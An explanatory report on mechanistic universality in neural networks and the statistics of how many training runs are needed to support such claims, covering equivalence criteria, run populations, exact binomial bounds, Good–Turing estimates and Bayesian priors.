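# How many training runs a claim of mechanistic universality needs

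## What a claim of mechanistic universality says

Mechanistic universality is the hypothesis that neural networks that learn the same task perform it by the same internal computation, whatever random choices were made in training. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its weights and internal activity. Most papers in the field examine a single network, so their findings may not hold for others, even those trained in the same way.

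### Training runs and seeds

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. Training runs batches of examples through the network and shifts the weights a little after each batch to reduce its errors. A training run is this whole process, from random starting weights to a finished network. The designers fix a recipe in advance: the architecture (the layout of the operations), the source of the data, the optimizer (the rule for shifting the weights) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each shift). A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, determines the rest. Training with the same recipe and a new seed gives a different network.

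In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-Base, a language model that Google had published, 25 times, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which partly explains why most researchers download one finished model and study that. Sellam and colleagues call such a model an artifact and contrast it with the procedure that produced it. A result about the artifact may reflect the procedure or may be an accident of one seed, and researchers can't tell which by studying the artifact alone.

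### Features, circuits and mechanisms

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The standard examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which reports curve detectors in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A network can represent a feature in a single neuron or in a weighted combination of many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the network's behaviour in the matching way. A neuron that activates when curves are present but has no such effect on behaviour would not meet this condition.

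The mechanism for a task is the internal computation that produces the network's answers. It is usually described as a circuit, which is a set of network components and connections that together carry out a computation. In InceptionV1, a car detector uses features from the layer below to detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In a larger circuit for dogs, one pathway detects heads that face left and a mirrored pathway detects heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

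Two networks can give the same answers by different mechanisms. Suppose the task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One network might keep a single on/off value and flip it at every 1. Another might count the 1s and check at the end whether the total is odd. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the first network holds on, on, off, on, while the second holds 1, 1, 2, 3, and both answer "odd". They agree on every possible string, so testing their answers can't distinguish them, but examining their internal states can. After two 1s, the first network is back in its starting state, while the second holds a 2.

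He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built an exact case of this kind from noisy units that compute parity (oddness or evenness). In one network the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a one-way chain. After a fixed delay, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials they run. If the experimenter also records one interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is.

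The same group then looked at 30 networks that had learned parity by ordinary training, all of them 100% accurate. In each one, they searched for the smallest set of units that carries the answer. To test a set, they had the network read one string while they overwrote those units with the values they take on a different string. The set passed if the output followed the transplanted values at least nine times in ten. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Language models that differed only in seed varied in a similar way. On a simple grammatical task, under a stricter threshold, some needed two attention heads (components that move information between words) and others needed three. A different count is weaker evidence against universality than a different algorithm would be, since a network could spread the same on/off value over two units or over three.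 Still, the parity networks differed in their internal arrangement even though all were perfectly accurate.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn the same features. They trained four image networks with the same architecture and dataset, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. Either the networks had learned radically different features that performed equally well, or they had learned largely the same features, which Li and colleagues called convergent learning. They found that some features recurred reliably across networks and others did not.

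Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the third of three claims in their essay, all of which they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image architectures, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. For better evidence, they said, a researcher would have to characterise several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. They did not consider correlated activity enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will often respond to the same pictures even though they are importantly different features.

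Their wording is broad, since "across models and tasks" covers any change at all. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) divide the question by whether the models differ in training settings, size, architecture, or the language or medium of the data. A change of seed is smaller than any of these. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) varied only the seed for that reason in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, hoping to get a rough bound on the similarity to expect under larger changes. If runs of a single recipe develop different mechanisms, there is little reason to expect the same mechanism in models that also differ in size and data.

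### Strong and weak universality

People can disagree about whether a set of networks shows universality because they mean different things by "the same". *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) drew the distinction that most later work uses. Strong universality is the claim that similarly trained networks all learn the same specific features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they share underlying principles, but that each network implements them with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. The paper's results on small arithmetic networks supported the weak claim and counted against the strong one.

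Barez and colleagues distinguish weak from strong universality slightly differently. Their weak form is convergence on algorithms or recurring computational patterns, and their strong form is convergence of the internal representations themselves towards a shared standard form. The two sets of definitions usually agree, but they can differ when networks represent the same things in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that features recur from seed to seed, but that their directions match only after one network's internal space is rotated to line up with the other's. Whether this is strong universality depends on whether features that match only after a rotation count as the same. There is a similar dispute about clock arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks with identical training data had learned quite separate circuits, and *On the geometry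 and topology of representations* (2025) replies that those circuits share one family of geometric shapes. The rest of this report uses the definitions of Chughtai and colleagues.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels on a finer scale, which help specify the kind of sameness a claim is about. The last column below applies these levels to the two imaginary parity networks, the one that flips a value and the one that counts.

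| Level | What the networks have in common | Example from Gurnee and colleagues | The flipper and the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same outputs for the same inputs | Two language models make the same next-word predictions | Match |
| Algorithmic | The same computational steps | Transformers trained to sort always learn one sorting algorithm | No match |
| Representational | The same information held inside | Every network represents a word's absolute position in the text | Partial: both hold odd or even, only the counter holds the total |
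| Implementation | Individual components that do the same specialised job | Each model has neurons for French text | No match |

Gurnee and colleagues add that these are usually matters of degree. A flipper that uses two units and one that uses three would match on the first three levels but only loosely on the fourth. Roughly, agreement on the algorithm is enough for weak universality, while the strong claim needs agreement further down the table.

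Even at the lowest level, researchers cannot identify "the same component" in two training runs by its number. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The first head of layer three in one run therefore has no particular reason to correspond to the first head of layer three in another. To say that both runs have the same circuit, a researcher must name something else they share, such as what the heads do or how they connect to other heads.

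### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues argued that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a periodic table of visual features and look entries up whenever they meet a new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Months of hand analysis on a small network make sense if the result carries over to the large ones people use. Chughtai and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues both conclude that otherwise the effort should go into automated methods that researchers can apply to each new model directly. Barez and colleagues warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others.

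The same problem affects tools that rely on a model's internals. Suppose a company builds a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect some property, such as whether a request is about weapons. The company then retrains the model by the same recipe with a new seed. If the new network stores that property along a different direction, the old probe's output will be noise. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* predicts that once the rotation is corrected for, tools that work on a network's activity, such as probes, will carry over better than tools that work on its individual weights and components. Its results on a toy transformer and on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, agree with this prediction, though both are far smaller than the models companies deploy.

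Researchers may also mistake an accident of training for a fact about the world. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ask whether two teams training the same architecture on the same data would get the same attention heads. In their example, a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease may appear to explain how the disease works. But if training with a different seed produces a different circuit with equally good predictions, researchers may learn nothing about biology from the first one.

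### The mechanism share

Claims of mechanistic universality become precise enough to test when they are stated in terms of the mechanism share, *p*, which is the fraction of runs in a population that learn the mechanism in question. The population is all the runs that a claim is about. For a claim about seeds, this is every network that a given recipe could produce. The plainest claim of universality is that *p* equals 1, and a more cautious version is that *p* is above some high figure, such as 0.9.

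If a researcher trains one network and finds the mechanism in it, this proves only that *p* is above zero. Even if *p* were 0.1, one in ten researchers who each trained a single network would find the mechanism. Researchers also seldom name the mechanism before they look. If a recipe led to ten different mechanisms equally often, a careful analyst would find one of them in any network it produced, and could write a paper that was correct in every detail about a mechanism that nine runs in ten lack. Finding a single network without the mechanism proves only that *p* is below 1, which refutes the plain claim but not the cautious one.

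Most circuit research is in this position. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that it typically examines one model, often at one moment of its training, so nobody knows whether a circuit found in GPT-2 Small would appear under another seed. More work on the same network would make the description of its mechanism more reliable but would not reduce the uncertainty about *p*, because *p* is a property of the population and the researcher has drawn only one member of it.

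The value of *p* also depends on how narrowly one describes the mechanism. If the 30 parity networks of He and colleagues are treated as runs of one recipe, all 30 fit the description "some set of at most four units carries the answer", but only 19 (63%) fit "the smallest such set has exactly three units". Both figures are only sample estimates of *p*, but they differ because the second description makes a stronger claim about the same networks, not because of sampling.

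A claim of universality should specify the population of models it covers as carefully as it specifies the mechanism. Trott notes that interpretability research has no settled idea of what a representative sample of language models would be, which makes it hard to say which models a finding is meant to cover. This difficulty mostly disappears when the claim covers only different seeds of one training recipe, since anyone who has the compute can draw new seeds at random and get a fair sample of the models the recipe produces. A claim about "transformers" or "language models" covers a far larger population, and any number of runs of one recipe will sample only a small part of it.

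## Stating the claim before training anything

A researcher who looks at the trained networks first can nearly always find one description that fits them all and another that divides them. Writing the claim down beforehand removes the temptation to pick whichever description suits the conclusion. The researcher has to specify what counts as the same mechanism, which runs the claim covers, how common the mechanism is supposed to be, and how to count runs that never learn the task.

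### The equivalence criterion

The equivalence criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding that two networks have the same mechanism. The hard part is choosing how much detail it should require.

If the claim required identical weights, no two runs would match, if only because the order of the units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) is as arbitrary as the order of attention heads. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's table of weights but not what the network computes. A network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weights, and σ acts on each unit separately. For any reordering P of the units, W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) gives the same output. Even ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders.

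At the other extreme, a criterion could require only that both networks produce correct answers, and then every successful network would match every other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, put the two extremes on one scale. They call a human-readable account of a network's computation an interpretation, and every circuit that fits it an implementation. The largest distance between any two implementations measures how coarse the interpretation is. If the interpretation is the full circuit, it has one implementation and the distance is zero. If the interpretation is a single step from input to output, and the researcher may line it up with the network in any way, every circuit fits.

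Sun and Toneva also built networks to show what happens in between. These networks check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates. For each algorithm, they produced 100 networks of varying size that follow it, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. The number of mechanisms among the 600 networks depends on the criterion for treating two mechanisms as the same.

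| Two networks match if they | Mechanisms among the 600 | Share of the most common |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at least 96% of cases correctly | 1 | 100% |
| Both sort, or both look for duplicates | 2 | 67% |
| Follow the same one of the six algorithms | 6 | 17% |
| Have identical weights | 600 | 0.2% |

These shares don't show what training tends to produce, because the researchers chose how many networks of each kind to make. Measurement also doesn't settle which criterion to use. Sun and Toneva used the internal activity of networks to score how hard it is to distinguish the algorithms they run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore separates sorting from duplicate-finding but also finds differences among the sorting algorithms, and a person still has to decide which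 differences matter.

A criterion can be too coarse without anyone noticing. To show that a network follows an algorithm, researchers often use an alignment map, which translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables. They check the map with a transplant test like that of He and colleagues, in which the output must change as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their maps passed the transplant test every time. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which avoids the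 problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. A criterion that relies on alignment maps must therefore specify which maps are allowed.

If the criterion uses a score, it also needs a cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal when its correlation with the best-matching neurons in other models exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5, and they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. An arbitrary cut-off does little harm if the researcher chooses it before seeing the scores.

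The criterion may also include where a component sits or when it forms. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word) in nine seeds of each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. The heads formed at about the same time in every run, around training step 1,000, but not always in the same layer. In the smallest model they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4. These runs match if the criterion includes timing, but some don't if it includes the layer.

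The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict how a model will handle unusual inputs may need only the algorithm, while someone who wants to reuse an edit to particular components needs those components to match. The dispute over clock arithmetic is partly about which level to use.

### The population of runs

Runs can differ in their starting weights, the order of the training data, the sample of data, the hyperparameters, the architecture and the hardware. A researcher defines the population of runs by stating which of these may vary and fixing the rest. "Different seeds" is too vague, because a seed may control the starting weights, the data order or both. Hardware is included because chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in different orders and so round them differently.

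Biderman and colleagues point out that studying a phenomenon across seeds means treating seed-specific details as noise. They want researchers to make that choice openly, and to do the same for other kinds of variation, such as the language of the training text.

A universality claim extends only to the conditions that varied across the training runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models and looked for induction heads, which are attention heads that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. None formed in models that saw 16 or fewer tokens at a time. If the researchers had trained a hundred models with different seeds, all on passages of 1,024 tokens, they might have found induction heads in every model but would not have learned whether models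 trained on short passages form them.

Some studies narrow the population on purpose. In a forked-run experiment, as Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers take one checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained network), continue training from it several times, and vary a single factor such as the data order. This can show whether the factor still affects the outcome at that stage. But all the continuations share their early training, so the result applies only to networks trained from that checkpoint.

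Imagine two studies with 56 training runs each. One uses a single recipe for every run, and the other uses 14 recipes for four runs each. Suppose a mechanism always appears under seven of the 14 recipes and never under the other seven. The 14-recipe study finds it in 28 runs, and the four runs of each recipe always agree, which shows that the recipe decides the outcome. The single-recipe study finds it in all 56 runs or in none, depending on which recipe it uses, and can't show that other recipes behave differently.

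The single-recipe study is better at finding exceptions within a recipe. If a recipe produces the mechanism in 80% of its runs, 56 runs will almost certainly include some without it, but there is a 41% chance that four runs will all have it (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). For a claim about recipes in general, the 14-recipe study has a sample size of 14, not 56. Those 14 represent other recipes only if the researcher drew them fairly from a stated range.

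In an extreme version of the many-recipe design, Aoyama and colleagues trained one model on each of 60 recipes for generated text. The recipes differed in how often pairs of tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed. Induction heads formed on one side of a fairly clear boundary and not on the other. For example, they never formed when the reliability was 0.1. With one run per recipe, the experiment shows roughly where the heads appear, but not whether a recipe close to the boundary produces them in every run or in half of them.

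*PolyPythias* (2025) offers a compromise, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. It found training largely stable, "with some exceptions". Ten runs per size are enough to reveal a common exception, and five sizes give some idea of whether a result depends on scale.

### Varying the starting weights and the data order separately

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much randomness in the starting weights and in the data order each contributes to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They trained language models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, with five models in each of three conditions. Their hardware gave exactly repeatable results, so only the starting weights and the data order could differ between runs.

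| What varied between the five runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.008207 |
| Starting weights only | 0.007605 |
| Data order only | 0.007213 |

Kim and colleagues' fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.6 for such a model, so the spread is around 0.2% of the loss. Fixing one source of randomness barely reduces it. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105, which is more than they observed. But five runs give only a rough estimate. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the top figure runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, so the results are too imprecise to rank the three conditions. They do suggest that either source alone can produce a spread of roughly this size, which agrees with earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite. Fixing only the starting weights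 is therefore unlikely to make the runs nearly identical.

These figures do not measure how much the mechanism varies. The loss is an average over many predictions, and two networks can reach the same average in different ways, as Sun and Toneva's 600 networks did with accuracy. Two networks can also follow the same algorithm but have different losses because one carries it out more precisely. A mechanism that matters for only a few predictions could be present in one run and missing from another with hardly any effect on the average. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which a smooth overall loss curve similarly hid sudden improvements in particular skills.

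Kim and colleagues also combined the predictions of several runs that differed only in seed. Combining three runs brought the loss below 3.43. This improved on a single run by more than 0.17, about twenty times the spread in loss between runs. Combining identical predictions would not have lowered the loss, so the runs must have predicted differently despite their similar losses. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the improvement.

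Different predictions do not prove different mechanisms, since runs could share a mechanism and make different errors with it. Kim and colleagues mention a theory in which the runs do differ internally because several features are each good enough for the task and each run happens to learn one of them, so combining the runs makes use of all the learned features. Their experiment did not test this theory by examining the models' internals.

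### The quantity claimed

"Networks learn this mechanism" could mean that some, most or nearly all of them do, and each reading implies a different range for the mechanism share, *p*.

| Claim | In terms of *p* | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism occurs | *p* > 0 | One run that has it |
| It occurs in most runs | *p* > 0.5 | Enough runs to rule out a share of half or less |
| It occurs in at least 95% of runs | *p* ≥ 0.95 | Enough runs to rule out any share below 95% |
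| It is equally common under recipes A and B | *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> differ by less than a stated margin | Enough runs of both recipes to rule out a larger difference |

The comparison between recipes needs a margin, say ten percentage points, because no finite number of runs can show that two shares are exactly equal. Without a margin, a researcher could train three networks under each recipe, find no significant difference and call the recipes equivalent, even though six runs could detect only a huge difference.

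Some methods, including Sun and Toneva's, compare two networks without identifying the mechanism in either. For these methods, the natural quantity to estimate is the chance that two randomly chosen runs match. If the mechanisms in the population have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, that chance is *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …. When 90% of runs learn one mechanism and 10% learn another, two runs match 82% of the time. Reading the pairwise figure as the main mechanism's share would therefore underestimate how common that mechanism is.

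### Runs that fail to learn the task

Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks, 80 of them learn the task, and 76 of those have the mechanism. The share is 76% if all runs count and 95% if only successful runs count. The lower figure describes what the training recipe produces, and the higher one describes how networks that learn the task solve it. Both are legitimate, but the researcher must state which one the claim uses, and can easily report both.

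Researchers also need to define success in advance. A researcher who sets the accuracy cut-off after examining the networks can raise it until only those that agree remain. Kim and colleagues describe how the choice of runs mattered in a neighbouring field. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues published a formula that predicts a language model's loss will keep falling as it trains on the same text more times. Before fitting the formula, they removed most of the runs that had overfitted, meaning that further repetition had made them worse on new text, and they disclosed this. When Kim and colleagues repeated the data enough times, the loss started to rise, contrary to the formula.

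Leaving out failed runs is sometimes unavoidable. Aoyama and colleagues plotted when induction heads emerged under different training settings, so they had to leave out the settings in which none emerged. They said so in the caption, but a reader who looked only at the plotted points would conclude that every setting produces induction heads.

A run may also lack a mechanism because training stopped too soon, so the claim should state the length of training. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of weight updates before induction heads appear, e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where B is the number of passages per update and C is the length of each passage in tokens. For their models with B and C both set to 16, the formula gives about 37,000 updates. Those models trained on a billion tokens, or about 3.9 million updates, and formed no induction heads. They had ample time to do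 so, unless the formula does not hold for such short passages.

### Turning a slogan into three claims

The claim that "Transformers learn induction heads" is too loose to test as it stands. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) conceded that their earlier definition was "a bit vague" and replaced it with a behavioural test. They show the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, and raises that token's predicted probability. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass by relying on which words usually go together.

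The slogan is false if its population is all transformers. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads do not occur in one-layer models, because the circuit needs attention heads in two different layers. Their study followed 34 transformers of various sizes through training. It is good evidence that the heads form in many kinds of model, but weaker evidence of how reliably any one recipe produces them.

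The behavioural test also doesn't determine which algorithm a model uses. A set of exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes two algorithms that would pass. In the first, a head finds the earlier copy of the current token and copies its position, and a later head attends to the position after that. In the second, a head stores information in each token about the token before it, and a later head searches for a token whose predecessor matches the current one. Models that encode position with rotary attention can't use the first algorithm, because rotary attention doesn't let heads copy positions in this way.

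The table gives three testable versions of the slogan. The score in the table is the prefix-matching score that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct earlier token. The cut-offs are examples, and another researcher could reasonably choose others.

| Claim | Criterion | Population | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small recipe reliably produces induction heads | At least one head scores above 0.5 at the end of training | Runs of a two-layer GPT-2 model trained on a billion tokens of English web text, 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update; starting weights and data order vary | *p* ≥ 0.95, counting every run |
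| These heads usually rely on stored information about the previous token | Blocking that information at least halves the head's score | Runs of the same recipe that have an induction head | *p* > 0.5 |
| Induction heads form early equally often in a small and a larger model | At least one head scores above 0.5 by step 2,000 | All runs of the Pythia-70M recipe and of the Pythia-410M recipe | The two shares differ by less than 10 points, counting every run |

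Aoyama and colleagues trained models from three seeds in each of six settings, including the one in the table, and induction heads emerged at similar times whatever the seed. This is consistent with the reliability claim, but three runs are far too few to establish 95%.

Their score cannot test the claim about the algorithm, because both algorithms would produce a high score. A researcher would have to intervene on the model, as the criterion requires. The choice of population also matters. GPT-2's position encoding allows both algorithms, so the claim could turn out to be false. That would be much less likely in a population of rotary models, where one of the two known algorithms is impossible.

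*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined. This suggests that model size makes little difference to when they form. However, the paper compares only one model of each size, so it cannot show how often a run of either size would miss the deadline. The ten seeds per size in *PolyPythias* would give a first estimate of that rate.

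## Choosing the number of runs

Finding a mechanism in every run is weaker evidence of universality than it looks. If ten runs of one Pythia size all formed induction heads by the deadline, the share of all possible runs of that size that would do so could still be as low as 74%.

### When every run agrees

Once a researcher has fixed the criterion and the population, each run either has the mechanism or lacks it. If a share *p* of the population has it, then *n* independent runs drawn at random all have it with probability *p*ⁿ. For five runs, that probability is 33% if *p* is 0.8 and 3% if *p* is 0.5. Finding the mechanism in all five runs is therefore evidence against a share of 50%, but it doesn't rule out a share of 80%.

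Researchers usually rule out any share *p* under which all *n* runs would agree less than 5% of the time. Solving *p*ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/n), which is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true share. Whatever the true share is, a bound computed this way will be too high in at most 5% of studies.

| Runs, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on *p* | Rule-of-three approximation |
|---|---|---|
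| 1 | 5.0% | none |
| 5 | 54.9% | 40% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 70% |
| 25 | 88.7% | 88% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 94% |
| 59 | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97% |
| 299 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

To support a claim that the share *p* is at least *p*₀, the number of agreeing runs, n, must be at least ln 0.05 / ln *p*₀. Five agreeing runs show only that *p* exceeds about 55%, which is enough to claim "most runs". Even if all 25 of Sellam and colleagues' BERT models agreed, they would support a share of only 89%. Claiming a share of 95% takes 59 agreeing runs, and claiming 99% takes 299. No number of runs can establish that *p* is exactly 1.

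The last column uses a shortcut from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have had no complications in n operations take 3/n as the upper 95% limit on the complication rate, provided n is above 30. For a mechanism present in all of n runs, the lower bound on *p* is therefore 1 − 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The rule is easy to remember and slightly cautious, but for five runs it gives 40%, while the exact bound is 55%.

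These figures assume that the researcher named the mechanism before looking at any run. Often the researcher finds a mechanism in the first network and then checks the others for it. The first run then matches by construction, and only the other n − 1 runs are evidence. Five agreeing runs then give a bound of 47%, and the 95% claim needs 60 runs.

### When some runs are exceptions

The same reasoning works when some runs lack the mechanism. If k of n runs have it, the lower bound is the value of *p* at which k or more successes would occur exactly 5% of the time:

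Σ C(n, j) *p*^j (1 − *p*)^(n−j) = 0.05, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. With 58 successes in 59 runs, this gives 92.2%, so one exception is enough to defeat a 95% claim that 59 agreeing runs would have supported.

A two-sided 95% interval also has an upper limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Most statistics packages compute it as the Clopper–Pearson interval. He and colleagues found that 19 of 30 parity networks needed exactly three units, which gives an interval from 44% to 80%. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so its lower end is the right figure when only a lower bound is needed. The lower end of a 95% interval is stricter, and by that standard a claim of 95% needs 72 agreeing runs instead of 59.

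Other popular methods are unsuitable near 100%, where most universality claims lie. The textbook interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed share and *n* is the number of runs. When every run agrees, this interval has zero width, even after only two runs. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs to estimate how much the result varies, has the same problem because resampling five agreeing runs always gives five agreeing runs.

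A better approximation, the Wilson interval, gives five agreeing runs a lower bound of 65%. But if the true share were 64%, five runs would all agree 11% of the time, and the bound would be too high each time. For this reason, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for a method that needs guaranteed coverage. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the exact interval is often wider than necessary.

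A researcher can also plan for exceptions. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to decide how many times to run a safety simulation, and *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) lists the numbers of runs required. The last column below adds the chance that a study of each size supports the 95% claim if the true share is 98%.

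| Exceptions allowed | Runs for a 95% claim | Runs for a 99% claim | Chance of supporting the 95% claim if *p* is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 70% |

The 59-run design needs the fewest runs but is also the most likely to reject a true claim. Even if *p* is 99%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 59 runs will lack the mechanism. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 simulation runs over 59 for a similar reason. The smaller design is valid, but its results tend to be overly conservative. Researchers have to choose a row before the first run.

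### Mechanisms the sample misses

A study may aim to catalogue every mechanism that a recipe produces. A mechanism with share q is absent from one run with probability 1 − q and from all n runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A mechanism with a 10% share is therefore absent from all of five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and from all of ten runs 35% of the time. A researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 runs for a mechanism with a 1% share.

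There may also be many rare mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism appears in 90% of runs and ten others appear in 1% each. A study of 59 runs would miss each of the ten with probability 55%, so on average it would miss between five and six of them. It could therefore describe the main mechanism well but the exceptions poorly.

Researchers don't need to know how many mechanisms exist to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new one. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is f₁/n, where n is the number of runs so far and f₁ is the number of mechanisms that have appeared in exactly one of them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find.

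Suppose that in 20 runs, 14 share one mechanism, four share another and the last two each have a mechanism of their own. Then f₁ is 2, and the next run has about a 10% chance of showing a new mechanism. This estimate comes from setting each run aside in turn and checking whether its mechanism appears among the other 19. It doesn't for two of the 20 runs, or 10%.

Only one of the 30 parity networks needed four units, while every other unit count occurred at least ten times. If each count is a separate mechanism, f₁ is 1 and the estimate is 1/30, or about 3%. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one network, and it depends on what counts as a match. If a match required identical weights, every run would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. That would be correct, because the next run would be unique too.

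The method fails when two or more runs all agree. f₁ is then zero, so the estimate is also zero, even though five agreeing runs are consistent with other mechanisms having a combined share of up to 45%. In that case the researcher should report the upper bound instead.

### The Bayesian version

The 95% in these bounds describes how often the procedure errs. Many readers would rather know the probability that *p* exceeds some figure, given the runs. Calculating that requires a prior, which describes how probable each value of *p* was before anyone trained a network. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

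After n agreeing runs, the uniform prior becomes a distribution with density (n + 1)*p*ⁿ, and the probability that *p* exceeds x is 1 − x^(n+1). The value that *p* exceeds with 95% probability is therefore 0.05^(1/(n+1)), as if the researcher had one more run. This value is 61% after five runs, and raising it to 95% takes 58 runs. The probability that the next run also has the mechanism is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five runs, but the probability that the next five all have it is only 55%.

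The uniform prior is one of several that statisticians regard as uninformative, and with few runs the choice among them matters a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compared such priors for events that have not yet occurred. After ten trials without the event, the upper limit on its rate was 24% under the uniform prior, but could be arbitrarily close to zero under a sufficiently U-shaped prior, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. For ten agreeing runs, the lower bound on *p* could therefore be anywhere from 76% to nearly 100%.

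Winkler and colleagues also showed that a cautious bound can mislead when used in another calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own prior, which drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%. A researcher who finds one apparent exception among many runs could make a similar error by using the lowest plausible value of *p*. That value makes exceptions seem common, so the researcher would too easily believe that this one is real and not a mistake in the analysis.

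### Whether theory can make a few runs enough

Winkler and colleagues recommend priors that use what is already known. In one of their examples, doctors gave a new contrast agent, a drug used in medical imaging, to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But an older agent was known to cause such reactions in 15 of 10,000 patients. With a prior based on that record, the limit falls to 0.11%.

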